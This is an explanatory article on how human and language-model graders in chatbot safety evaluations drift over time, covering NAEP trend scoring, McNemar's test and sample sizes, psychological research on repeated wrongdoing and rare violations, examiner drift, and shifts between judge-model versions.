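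School-testing programmes have the same problem as a safety evaluator who compares April's scores with June's, because higher scores can come from better pupils or from more lenient marking. NAEP checks for changes in marking with trend scoring, in which current scorers also mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers answers that nine-year-olds wrote in a 2012 reading test, which scorers marked again eight years later, in 2020.

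The second scores usually come from different people, so memory isn't a concern even when the gap is short. But trend scoring shows whether the programme's overall standards have changed, not whether any one scorer has been consistent. It also depends on scorers applying the same rules years later, so NAEP staff record every change to a question's scoring documentation and review the record before scoring the question again.

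NAEP publishes re-scoring results for each question. For a 2008 mathematics test, NCES's *Range of Response Codes, Percent Agreement, and Cohen's Kappa or Intraclass Correlation* lists the number of answers re-scored alongside the agreement statistics. The standard for good agreement depends on the question. NCES expects close to 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question but would accept 60% on a complex writing task with six score points. It compares agreement across years with the agreement between scorers in the earlier year, because the earlier figure shows how much inconsistency to expect when standards haven't changed.

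NAEP has checked for drift with a t statistic, the average difference between the new and old scores divided by its standard error. NCES describes a rule that stopped scoring whenever t fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. The trainer and supervisor then decided how to correct the problem, usually by discussing answers with the raters or retraining them. With large samples, the rule stopped scoring about 15% of the time when nothing had changed.

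That is much more sensitive than McNemar's test at the 0.05 level. If a safety grader re-scored 100 responses and changed only three, all from fail to pass, t would be 1.75, enough to stop the scoring, while McNemar's exact p-value would be 0.25. A test this sensitive seems reasonable for a single grader as well, provided that it only prompts them to reread the rubric and discuss some examples, because missing real drift could make a whole set of comparisons wrong.

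The 15% may be too low for some of NAEP's samples, because they include extra answers with rare scores. In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, a mixture like this generally increased the t-test's false alarms. They also say that if the drift is serious, a testing programme may treat a question as a different question in each of the two years, or drop it.

NAEP has enough answers and scorers to use large samples. In 2022, 128 scorers marked about two million mathematics answers. To check agreement within a year, a second scorer marks about 1,000 answers to each question in the larger assessments and about 500 in the smaller ones. Few safety evaluations have that many responses, and fewer still have an expert with time to grade them twice.

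### How many responses are enough?

McNemar's exact test needs at least six changed verdicts to reach the 0.05 level. A grader who changes 6% of their verdicts will change about one if they re-score 20 responses, so the test has almost no chance of revealing drift. If they re-score 100, they will change six on average, but fewer than six about 44% of the time. Table C's significant result therefore involved some luck. The grader would need to re-score about 130 responses for an 80% chance of at least six changes.

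Perfect agreement in a small sample isn't very reassuring either. A grader who changes almost 10% of verdicts in the long run still has about a 5% chance of re-scoring 30 responses without changing any. When no verdicts change, dividing three by the number of responses gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the grader's long-run rate of change. That limit is about 3% after 100 responses and 1% after 300.

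Kappa also needs more responses when fails are rare. A simple formula for its standard error is:

standard error = √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With n = 100 re-scored responses, the square root is 0.024 for Tables A and B. Dividing it by 0.50 gives a standard error of about 0.05 for Table A, and dividing it by 0.095 gives 0.25 for Table B. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of kappa, so it runs from 0.79 to 0.97 for Table A and from −0.12 to 0.86 for Table B. Table B's interval includes everything from no agreement beyond chance to excellent agreement.

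The simple formula treats chance agreement as known exactly. A fuller formula gives 0.20 for Table B, which is still far too large to be useful. By the simple formula, a grader would have to re-score about 2,770 responses to estimate Table B's kappa as precisely as 100 responses estimate Table A's.

Many researchers use the bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals. For 100 re-scored responses, a computer draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the statistic, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Im drew whole tasks instead of single conversations, because the study's 2,160 conversations came from 90 tasks and conversations about the same task tend to be alike. An evaluator who collects several responses to each prompt should likewise draw whole prompts, keeping each prompt's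 responses together.

The bootstrap fails when a cell of the two-by-two table is empty. No response in Table C went from pass to fail, so no resample can contain such a change, even though the grader might change as many as 3% of passes to fails in the long run. The bootstrap interval for the drop in the fail rate runs from 2 to 11 percentage points, which makes drift look certain, although the evidence is only six changes.

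Other tables cause the same problem. If the grader repeats every verdict, kappa is 1 in each resample that contains both fails and passes, so the interval has zero width. If they mark three of 100 responses as fails in the first session and none in the second, kappa is 0 in about 95% of resamples and undefined in the rest.

Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem. For Table C, the exact 95% interval for the share of changes that go toward passing runs from 54% to 100%. That is consistent with a strong shift toward leniency, but also with changes that go toward passing only slightly more than half the time.

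The table below estimates how many randomly chosen responses a grader must re-score to have an 80% chance of a significant result on McNemar's exact test. It uses the bell-curve model of the grader. A small shift moves the grader's threshold by 0.25 standard deviations and a large shift moves it by 0.65, as in Table C. The last column adds as much random error as the grader makes in Table B.

| Fail rate, first session | Shift toward leniency | Fail rate, second session | Responses needed without error | Responses needed with error |
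|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | Small | 40% | 80 | 220 |
| **50%** | Large | 26% | 30 | 40 |
| **20%** | Small | 14% | 125 | 340 |
| **20%** | Large | 7% | 60 | 75 |
| **5%** | Small | 2.9% | 375 | 950 |
| **5%** | Large | 1.1% | 200 | 250 |
| **2%** | Small | 1.1% | 850 | 2,100 |
| **2%** | Large | 0.3% | 475 | 600 |

An evaluator who can't re-score hundreds of responses could add a separate set of borderline ones, whose verdicts are most likely to change when the threshold moves. In the same model, about 130 responses exactly at the threshold would be enough to detect the small shift, compared with 950 random ones at a 5% fail rate. Somebody other than the grader should choose them, since choosing them by the grader's first scores could create false drift. The grader will change many more verdicts on these responses than on ordinary ones, so the evaluator still needs a random sample to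 estimate overall agreement and the effect on the fail rate.

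## Why would a grader become more lenient, and do graders usually do so?

Graders' standards change, but research doesn't show that they usually become more lenient. People judge a wrongdoing slightly less harshly when they have read about it before, which would make a grader more lenient. Growing confidence can make a grader stricter, while tiredness, practice and a shortage of bad responses can have either effect. Some examiners have become stricter and others more lenient, and very little of the research concerns safety grading.

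### Wrongdoing seems milder the second time

Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, ran seven experiments in which 3,301 people judged business misconduct, the sharing of fake news and various everyday wrongs. They rated an act as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read the same description of it. This seems to happen because people feel less angry when they read about a wrong again, and so condemn it less. When Effron told participants to judge by reason instead of emotion, the effect disappeared.

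Those participants judged the acts within minutes of first reading about them. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect holds in daily life. For 15 days they texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a baby for crying. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was, from 0 to 100, in eight headlines they had received and eight new ones. The researchers varied which headlines each person received, so the repeated ones did not describe milder acts than the new ones.

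Repeated wrongdoings scored 1.4 points lower, about half the difference in comparable laboratory experiments. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) studied wrongdoings that participants encountered through several news outlets or social-media users. The online supplement describes two more experiments of this kind.

| Experiment | People | New wrongdoings | Repeated wrongdoings | Difference |
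|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headlines texted over 15 days** | 607 | 80.85 | 79.40 | 1.4 |
| **Headlines from different news outlets** | 1,003 | 70.52 | 68.65 | 1.9 |
| **One headline shared by different users** | 807 | 75.67 | 72.58 | 3.1 |

Blind re-scoring involves this kind of repetition. By the second session, the grader has already read every repeated response. They might therefore pass more of them the second time, even if their standard for new responses hasn't changed. In that case, the re-scoring would create some of the drift it was supposed to measure.

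The effect is probably too small to matter much. In the last two experiments in the table, one person's ratings of different headlines typically had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so repetition shifted ratings by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations. In the threshold model, that would lower a 50% fail rate to between 46% and 48%, and a 5% fail rate to between 4.0% and 4.4%. Repetition could not plausibly explain Table C, which would require a shift of 0.65 standard deviations. The conversion is rough because all the headlines described misconduct, whereas most chatbot responses on a near-saturated criterion are harmless.

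Each further repetition adds less. Pillai and colleagues found that ratings changed with the logarithm of the number of times a person had seen the headline, by about half a point for each doubling, so going from one reading to two had as much effect as going from eight to 16. An evaluator who has a grader re-score the same set every month should therefore worry most about the first few repeats.

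An evaluator could separate repetition from drift by randomly splitting one pool of responses in half and having the grader score one half in April and both halves in June. If the grader fails fewer of the responses they have already seen than of the new ones in June, repetition is the likely reason. If the June fail rate is lower than April's for both halves, the grader's standard has probably changed. But detecting an effect as small as the one in these experiments would take thousands of responses.

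Desensitisation could also build up over a grader's whole workload. Someone who reads responses about self-harm all week might react less to the next one, even if its wording is new. The evidence for this is thinner. The effect doesn't depend on identical text, because it also appeared when participants read different outlets' headlines about the same wrongdoing. But a new response that encourages self-harm is a new wrongdoing. These experiments compare repeated wrongdoings with new ones, so they can't show whether reading about one makes people more lenient toward others like it.

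A repeated wrongdoing can also seem worse if the repetition suggests that many people disapprove of it. When Brady and Effron showed participants more than a million negative reactions to each repeated wrongdoing, repetition still dulled people's emotions but no longer made their judgments more lenient, apparently because the signs of disapproval offset the dulled emotions. A grader who recognises a repeat and assumes that somebody complained about it might likewise grade it more harshly, which is another reason to shuffle repeats among new responses.

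The effect seems fairly well supported. Effron and Raj (2019), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people consider fake news less unethical to publish and share once they have seen the headline. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, confirmed this with a larger and more recent set of false headlines. It is less certain that the effect applies to a grader with a rubric, because Effron's instruction to use reason was enough to remove it. A criterion such as "the response names a crisis service" also leaves little room for anger, much less than "the response is harmful" does.

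### Rare violations can pull either way

On a near-saturated criterion, a grader may read 50 acceptable responses between one violation and the next. Two well-known lines of research lead to opposite predictions about how this affects the grader's judgment.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling some purple dots blue. Similarly, when unethical research proposals became rarer, participants began to reject proposals that had seemed innocuous. Warning participants about the effect, or paying them to resist it, didn't prevent it.

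A grader who behaved this way would become stricter as violations became rarer. The cause may be less specific to rarity than the effect's original name suggests. In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), Levari argues that the effect follows from an older theory, in which people judge each item partly by how it ranks among the others they have seen. The worst of 50 mild responses can then seem bad enough to fail.

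Research on visual search suggests that graders would drift toward leniency. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to need more evidence before they report a target.

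Feedback explains at least part of the conflict. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu and colleagues, 2021), people classified coloured dots, and some were told after each dot whether they were right. When blue dots were rare, people who got feedback became more reluctant to call a dot blue, as in visual search. People without feedback became more willing, as in Levari's experiments. Safety graders usually work without an answer key, so on this evidence they would become stricter.

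But a safety grader has to find violations as well as judge them. If the violation is one sentence near the end of a long and otherwise sensible response, a grader who expects to find nothing may skim past it. The same grader could become harsher on borderline responses that catch their attention while missing less noticeable violations. Some verdicts would change from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, which would look like noise in a test for drift in one direction.

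This research also gives evaluators a reason to be careful about re-scoring extra fails. In the earlier example, the grader re-scored every fail but only a fifth of the passes, so fails rose from 5% of the original set to 21% of the re-scored one. If the new mix changed the grader's judgment, weighting can't undo that. Spreading the repeats among many new responses would keep the mix closer to the original.

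### What the grader has just read

The scores a grader has just given can affect the next one. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. The essays reached the raters in random order, so a good essay was no more likely to follow other good ones. Even so, raters gave higher scores when more of their previous nine scores had been high (at least 16 out of 20), an effect psychologists call assimilation.

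If all nine previous scores were high, the next was 1.8 points (40% of a standard deviation) higher than if none were. Such runs were very rare. When four of the previous nine scores were high instead of one, a more common difference, the next score was about 0.6 points higher. The effect varied widely between raters and was smaller among those who had more experience and whose scores agreed better with their colleagues'. A rater whose leniency rose and fell over the five days of scoring might also produce runs of high scores, although Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the errors in neighbouring scores were related.

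Older experiments found the opposite, a contrast effect in which a mediocre essay scores higher after poor essays than after good ones. Most used inexperienced raters who scored only a few essays. Zhao and colleagues think assimilation is more likely when experienced raters work quickly through similar material, as a safety grader would near the end of a long batch. In medical assessment, three experiments had found moderate contrast effects. But Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, found none in a real exam. Performances averaged 19.5 after stronger candidates and 18.9 after weaker ones, a difference that could be due to chance and is in the opposite direction from a contrast effect.

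If the order is random and the mix of responses is the same in both sessions, these effects only add noise. If the mix changes, they can shift scores in one direction. Suppose June's chatbot is safer than April's, so the grader passes longer runs of responses in June. Assimilation would make the grader more lenient toward borderline responses from the safer chatbot, which would exaggerate its improvement. A contrast effect would make the improvement look smaller.

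Tiredness could also matter. The closest evidence to safety grading comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), a study that recruited 917 people to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One group went through up to 50 tweets looking for hate speech, then went through the same tweets again looking for offensive language. Another group did the two passes in the opposite order.

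| | Share flagged, first pass | Share flagged, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive language** | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| **Hate speech** | 33.5% | 31.8% |

Annotators flagged fewer tweets in the second pass for both categories. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch. But the annotators were also reading every tweet for the second time, so desensitisation could also explain the drops. In the threshold model, the drops are shifts of about 0.12 and 0.05 standard deviations, close to what we would expect from the repetition experiments.

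Question order alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in tweets flagged as offensive. Two other groups answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next, and they flagged almost the same share as offensive whichever question came first (58.5% and 58.8%). So the drop appeared only when the second question came in a separate pass. But these percentages come from different groups of people, and nobody answered the same question twice, so the study can't show how an individual's threshold changed.

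Fatigue doesn't always make a grader more lenient. A tired grader who skims and passes anything without an obvious problem will fail fewer responses. But if nearly all responses meet a criterion, a tired grader who reads everything and judges more erratically will fail more of them, as the threshold model predicts.

### Learning can move the threshold for good reasons

A grader's standards may also change because they have understood the task better. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write criteria for a language model's outputs and grade examples. As they graded, participants added criteria for mistakes they hadn't anticipated and reinterpreted old ones in light of what the model produced. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and argue that people can't fully specify criteria before they have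 graded some outputs.

Criteria drift can make a grader stricter or more lenient, and neither is inherently more likely. A grader who notices that a chatbot politely discourages users from seeing a doctor may start to fail responses they would have passed in April. Another may realise that general information about medication is harmless and start to pass responses they used to fail. A change in the rubric's wording is visible, but if only the grader's interpretation changes, the rubric looks the same in both sessions.

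In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) compared people's labels before and after a long task. The 25 annotators read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, each dialogue contained. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

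The annotators applied 1,821 technique labels the first time and 1,816 the second, but on average they repeated only 65% of the original labels for a technique. The two kinds of annotator also moved in opposite directions.

| | Techniques marked per dialogue, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychologists and communication experts** | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| **Teenagers, parents and teachers** | 2.68 | 2.51 |

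If marking a technique is like failing a response, the experts became stricter and the others more lenient. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the paper reports statistically significant increases only for the experts' written observations, such as the possible consequences of giving in, which rose from 2.28 to 3.27 per dialogue. The use of individual labels also changed even though the total was stable. Annotators used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more, apparently because they replaced a vague impression with a more specific technique. A safety evaluator who tracked only the total number of fails across a rubric could miss a similar shift between criteria.

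Markiewicz and colleagues think the later labels were better. Annotators worked faster, felt more confident and gave more detailed answers. Language models that learned from the later labels also did slightly better on the main set of dialogues. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given 30 examples, its score for matching the annotators' labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is a perfect match.

The model results are weak evidence of improvement, though. The same annotators labelled the main set between their two attempts at the 30 dialogues. If they had developed shared habits during the main task, their second attempt would match the main set's labels better whether or not those habits were sound. The gain also disappeared when the researchers used a looser rule for combining labels. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and hardly changed among the others, and the small overall rise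 was not statistically significant. The annotators became more confident in their answers, but in a workload survey they rated their own performance lower than before.

A grader working alone who has scored 1,000 responses probably knows more about how chatbots fail than they did at first, so it would be odd to treat their early judgments as the correct standard. But if they graded one chatbot before learning this and another afterwards, the two fail rates aren't comparable, even if every change in their grading was an improvement.

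### Examiners who drift

Practical medical exams provide more direct evidence about whether graders become more lenient or stricter, because examiners score one candidate after another on the same task. Yeates and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. McLaughlin and colleagues (2009) found that scores rose by an average of 0.88% per station over ten stations, so a trainee scored almost 9% higher on a station at the end than at the start. Hope and Cameron found that scores in an undergraduate exam fell by 0.14% per station, a drop of about 3% between the first group of candidates and the last. An exam for nurses in Ontario showed no general trend, although scores fell at one of its 12 stations.

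All three studies compared scores for different performances, so rising scores could mean that examiners had become more lenient or that candidates had warmed up and improved. Comparing scores for April's chatbot with scores for June's has the same problem.

Yeates and colleagues avoided this problem by using identical performances. In an exam for third-year medical students at Keele University, examiners scored four filmed performances in between live candidates. Some examiners saw a given film among their first eight performances, while others saw it later. Each examiner saw some films early and others late, so differences in examiners' average strictness couldn't explain the result.

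The films scored 19.9 on average when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them late, on a scale from 6 to 27. This drift toward severity is 6.2% of the scale's range, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is larger than the small shift of 0.25 in the sample-size table. About 24% of all performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for a 6.2% difference to change the result.

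This is better evidence than the earlier studies offer, but Yeates and colleagues call it tentative. It rests on 157 scores from 38 examiners, who knew which performances were films. When the researchers analysed all the exam's scores, including those for live candidates, they found no significant drift, though the estimate was still a fall of 0.06 points per performance, or about half a point over eight performances. Both estimates were of falling scores, and the larger analysis may have missed a real effect because live candidates vary so much.

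Yeates and colleagues consider whether examiners become stricter because they are reluctant to fail anyone while unsure of the standard. After a dozen candidates, they may know what to expect and feel able to give low marks. A safety grader could plausibly do the same, passing doubtful responses in the first week and failing them by the third. If so, practice would make the grader stricter while repetition made them more lenient, and the fail rate would depend on which effect was stronger.

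Studies of school essays suggest that individual markers' strictness changes more than the group's overall strictness. In *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Congdon and McQueen, 2000), 16 markers scored pupils' writing over seven days and then scored the first day's work again at the end. Ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no significant overall drift among the markers of a national writing test in England, but individual markers' strictness was unstable over time.

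In a testing programme with hundreds of markers, the strict and lenient ones may balance out. When an evaluation has only one grader, that grader becoming more lenient changes every result, so evidence that markers stay steady on average offers little reassurance.

### Which direction should an evaluator expect?

None of these studies had graders score chatbot responses against a safety rubric on two occasions. The hate-speech labels and the dialogues about manipulating teenagers are the closest in subject matter. Shankar's practitioners graded a language model's outputs, but not for safety. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of headlines, coloured dots, luggage-style images, essays and medical students.

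The strongest evidence for leniency comes from several large experiments on repeated wrongdoing, which agree with each other but found only a tiny effect. The best-controlled study of examiners found a larger shift toward severity, but over a few hours instead of weeks, and in a task that involved nothing morally shocking. A clinician who reads about self-harm for two months might be pushed in both directions, and any prediction about which effect would be stronger is a guess.

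An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume leniency when choosing a statistical test. If five verdicts change and all five go from fail to pass, a one-sided test for leniency gives a p-value of 0.031, while a two-sided test gives 0.0625. The one-sided result would count as significant only because the evaluator had ruled out the possibility that the grader had become stricter, which the evidence doesn't justify. A fixed correction for leniency would be just as hard to defend, because if the grader had become stricter, it would make the results even less accurate.

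## Is a language model a more consistent grader than a person?

A language model can be a very consistent grader as long as nobody changes the model, the prompt or the settings. But a consistent model may repeat the same mistakes, and replacing it can shift the results as much as human drift would. In one safety evaluation, switching judge models cut the share of responses marked as harmful compliance from 12.1% to 4.7%.

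### What a second session means for a model

An evaluator re-scores a response with a model by sending the same prompt and rubric again. If each request contains one response and starts a new conversation, the model has no memory of its earlier verdict, can't tire near the end of a batch, and can't be influenced by the response graded before it. The evaluator can therefore re-score immediately, without waiting two weeks or hiding the repeats among new responses, but needs to turn off caching, which returns a stored answer instead of generating a new one.

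Verdicts can still change because a model generates text by sampling, drawing each word or part of a word from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so its verdicts should repeat. On a provider's servers, the verdicts sometimes vary anyway, probably because of small numerical differences between runs.

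A verdict can also change because the evaluator reworded the prompt or the provider released a new version of the model. Variation from sampling is like the noise in a human grader's scores, and rewording the prompt is like revising the rubric. A new model version is most like human drift, because the written rubric stays the same but the way the grader applies it may change.

### Running the same prompt again

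*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judge models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. In another, they read two chatbot conversations and chose the better one or called a tie. The table gives each model's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy on the summaries against human labels.

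| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, conversations | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1** | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| **Qwen 3** | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking the model to reason step by step changed self-agreement on the summaries by less than 0.02.

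Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate. The evidence is thin, since accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the typical variation between single runs. Taking the majority verdict raised accuracy more, but only by one to three points. If Qwen 3's mistakes had been independent between runs, a majority of three would have been right about 89% of the time instead of 80.6%.

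Repeating runs helps so little because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated the correlation in errors between runs of the same model at temperature 0.7. For Qwen3 models on one benchmark, it was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean every run was wrong about the same items.

Temperature seems to affect how much a judge's scores vary between runs much more than how strict the judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated runs, depending on the model. But lowering it from 0.7 to 0 changed no model's average essay score by more than 9 points out of 1,000. The strictest model scored essays an average of 189 points below the human reference, and averaging more of its runs would measure that gap more precisely without reducing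 it.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that general-purpose models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their safety verdicts on unchanged cases, while a purpose-built classifier changed at most 1%. The crowdworkers changed about a quarter of their labels, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the crowdworkers were labelling texts that other annotators had already disagreed about. Haldar and Hockenmaier couldn't compare models with people directly either, because their benchmarks contain no repeat ratings by the same person.

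### The same mistake every time

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models, all at temperature 0. To test consistency, the study ran the same items three to five times on 17 of the models. On MT-Bench, the benchmark of paired conversations that Haldar and Hockenmaier also used, self-agreement ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent model, with a self-agreement of 0.992, but it was also the most biased by the order of the responses. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour each position half of the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a self-agreement of 0.988, did so about 62% of the time. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, Qwen 3 8B changed 37% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the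 order.

A safety grader that sees one response at a time can't have position bias, but it could still react consistently to the wrong feature, like the person who passed every response with a hotline number. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that translation alone could change judges' safety verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judge models on 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on chatbots. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss, and high self-agreement wouldn't make their verdicts more useful.

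### A gap that balanced labels can't explain

Norman and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded Cohen's kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute the gap to the balance among the three human labels (first response, second response or tie), which they say puts chance agreement at about one third.

That explanation doesn't fit the figures. The gap between raw agreement and kappa equals chance agreement × (1 − kappa). Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which implies:

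chance agreement = (0.849 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

The same calculation gives a chance agreement between 0.66 and 0.72 for all 21 judges. If chance agreement had been one third, Gemini's kappa would have been 0.77, only about eight points below its raw agreement. Balanced labels keep chance agreement low, so they can't explain why it appears so high.

A more likely reason is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues excluded the comparisons that people called a tie from raw agreement, but apparently included them in kappa. Suppose people call 15% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly between the two responses, while a judge splits its verdicts evenly and never calls a tie. If the judge matches 84.9% of the human labels that aren't ties, it matches only 72% of all the labels. Chance agreement is then 0.425 and kappa is 0.52, almost the same as Gemini's.

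Haldar and Hockenmaier's results support the same conclusion. They included ties as a label on MT-Bench, and their three judges matched 56% to 72% of the human labels, compared with 79% to 85% in Norman and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, which could explain some of the difference.

An agreement rate of 85% on balanced labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean a kappa of about 0.5. If Norman and colleagues had left ties out of both figures and the remaining labels were evenly split, Gemini's kappa would have been about 0.70.

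### When a new model replaces the old one

Yang and colleagues tested how replacing the judge model affects accuracy. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax, using McNemar's test on items that both models in a pair had judged. After correction for multiple tests, only two of the 18 comparisons showed a significant change, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

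The MiniMax verdicts may still have changed. The test compared how many items each model got right, so 50 new mistakes and 50 corrections would cancel out. It also can't show whether a judge became stricter, since a stricter judge may be right about more violations and wrong about more acceptable responses.

*MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, shows a difference in strictness between two models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same 190 chatbot turns with the same prompt at temperature 0. GPT-4o marked 23 turns (12.1%) as complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 marked nine (4.7%). They disagreed about compliance on 14 turns, all of which only GPT-4o marked as complying.

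This is the same pattern as in Table C, with more data. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, and the estimated shift under the threshold model is 0.5 standard deviations. An evaluator who used GPT-4o in April and GPT-5.2 in June could easily have reported that the chatbot had become much safer.

Changing the judge can reverse which chatbot looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge counted an attack as successful 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

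These examples compare quite different judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied updates within the same model family by having the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table combines its results with the version changes in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

| Version change | Material | Change in strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Essays | More lenient by 45 points out of 1,000 |
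| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | Stricter by 133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | Stricter by 19 points |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Essays | More lenient by 125 points |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | Essays | Stricter by 71 points |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Proposals | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Proposals | Stricter by 0.11 standard deviations, possibly by chance |
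| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Proposals | Stricter by 0.73 standard deviations |

Newer versions weren't consistently stricter or more lenient, so an evaluator can't predict whether an update will raise or lower scores. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so adding a fixed number of points to every score wouldn't undo the change.

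Mistral's update from 3.1 to 3.2 was worse. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific explanation for each. A safety judge with this fault might describe a violation accurately and then pass the response anyway. An evaluator who read only the explanations would miss the problem.

Zhang and Yang also had each version score the proposals twice, to measure how much the ranking changed without an update. Every update changed the ranking more than a repeat run did, so sampling alone couldn't explain the differences.

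### Catching a silent update

Some version changes are easy to notice. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, and all 12 of the study's test requests failed. But providers can also update a model without changing its name. The evaluator then still receives verdicts and may not realise that a different version produced them.

*Who Drifted* (2026) describes a simple equivalent of blind re-scoring for a language model judge, which is to mix a fixed set of human-labelled items into its normal work. Any change in the judge's scores on those items, beyond sampling noise, must come from the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, re-scoring 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

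A pass/fail safety judge would need a larger set, because a verdict carries much less information than a score out of 1,000. By the earlier estimates, detecting a small shift on a near-saturated criterion could take nearly 1,000 responses. Re-scoring that many would be a heavy burden for a clinician, but a model can usually do it quickly.

### Can a fixed model reveal a person's drift?

An evaluator with one human grader could use a model as the second grader. Suppose the person fails eight of 100 responses in April and the model fails ten. In June, on 100 new responses, the person fails two and the model fails nine. If the model hasn't changed, this suggests the person has become more lenient. The surest way to keep the model unchanged is to download a copy and use the same prompt and settings each time.

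A fixed model can still become less accurate when the responses change. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because it encounters new kinds of cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a judge validated on one chatbot's responses may be less accurate on another's. For example, June's chatbot might give safer advice in a style that the model wrongly fails. The person would then be right to fail fewer responses, but would look lenient compared with the model's steady fail rate.

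Running the model again on April's responses shows only whether the model has changed, so the person has to re-score them too. The model is more useful for deciding when the person should re-score. It can grade every batch, and a growing gap between its fail rate and the person's is a good reason to re-score sooner. The evaluator should still choose the responses at random, because re-scoring only those that the model failed and the person passed would make the person seem to have drifted even if they hadn't.

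## What does drift do to a safety result, and what should a single-grader evaluation report?

Drift can make two equally safe chatbots look very different if the grader's threshold moves between scoring one and scoring the other. With the shift in Table C, the chatbot scored first would have a fail rate of 8% and the second 2%, which looks like a fourfold improvement in safety. The best protection is to have the grader score both chatbots' responses together in random order. If that isn't possible, the evaluator needs to measure the shift and publish it with the fail rates.

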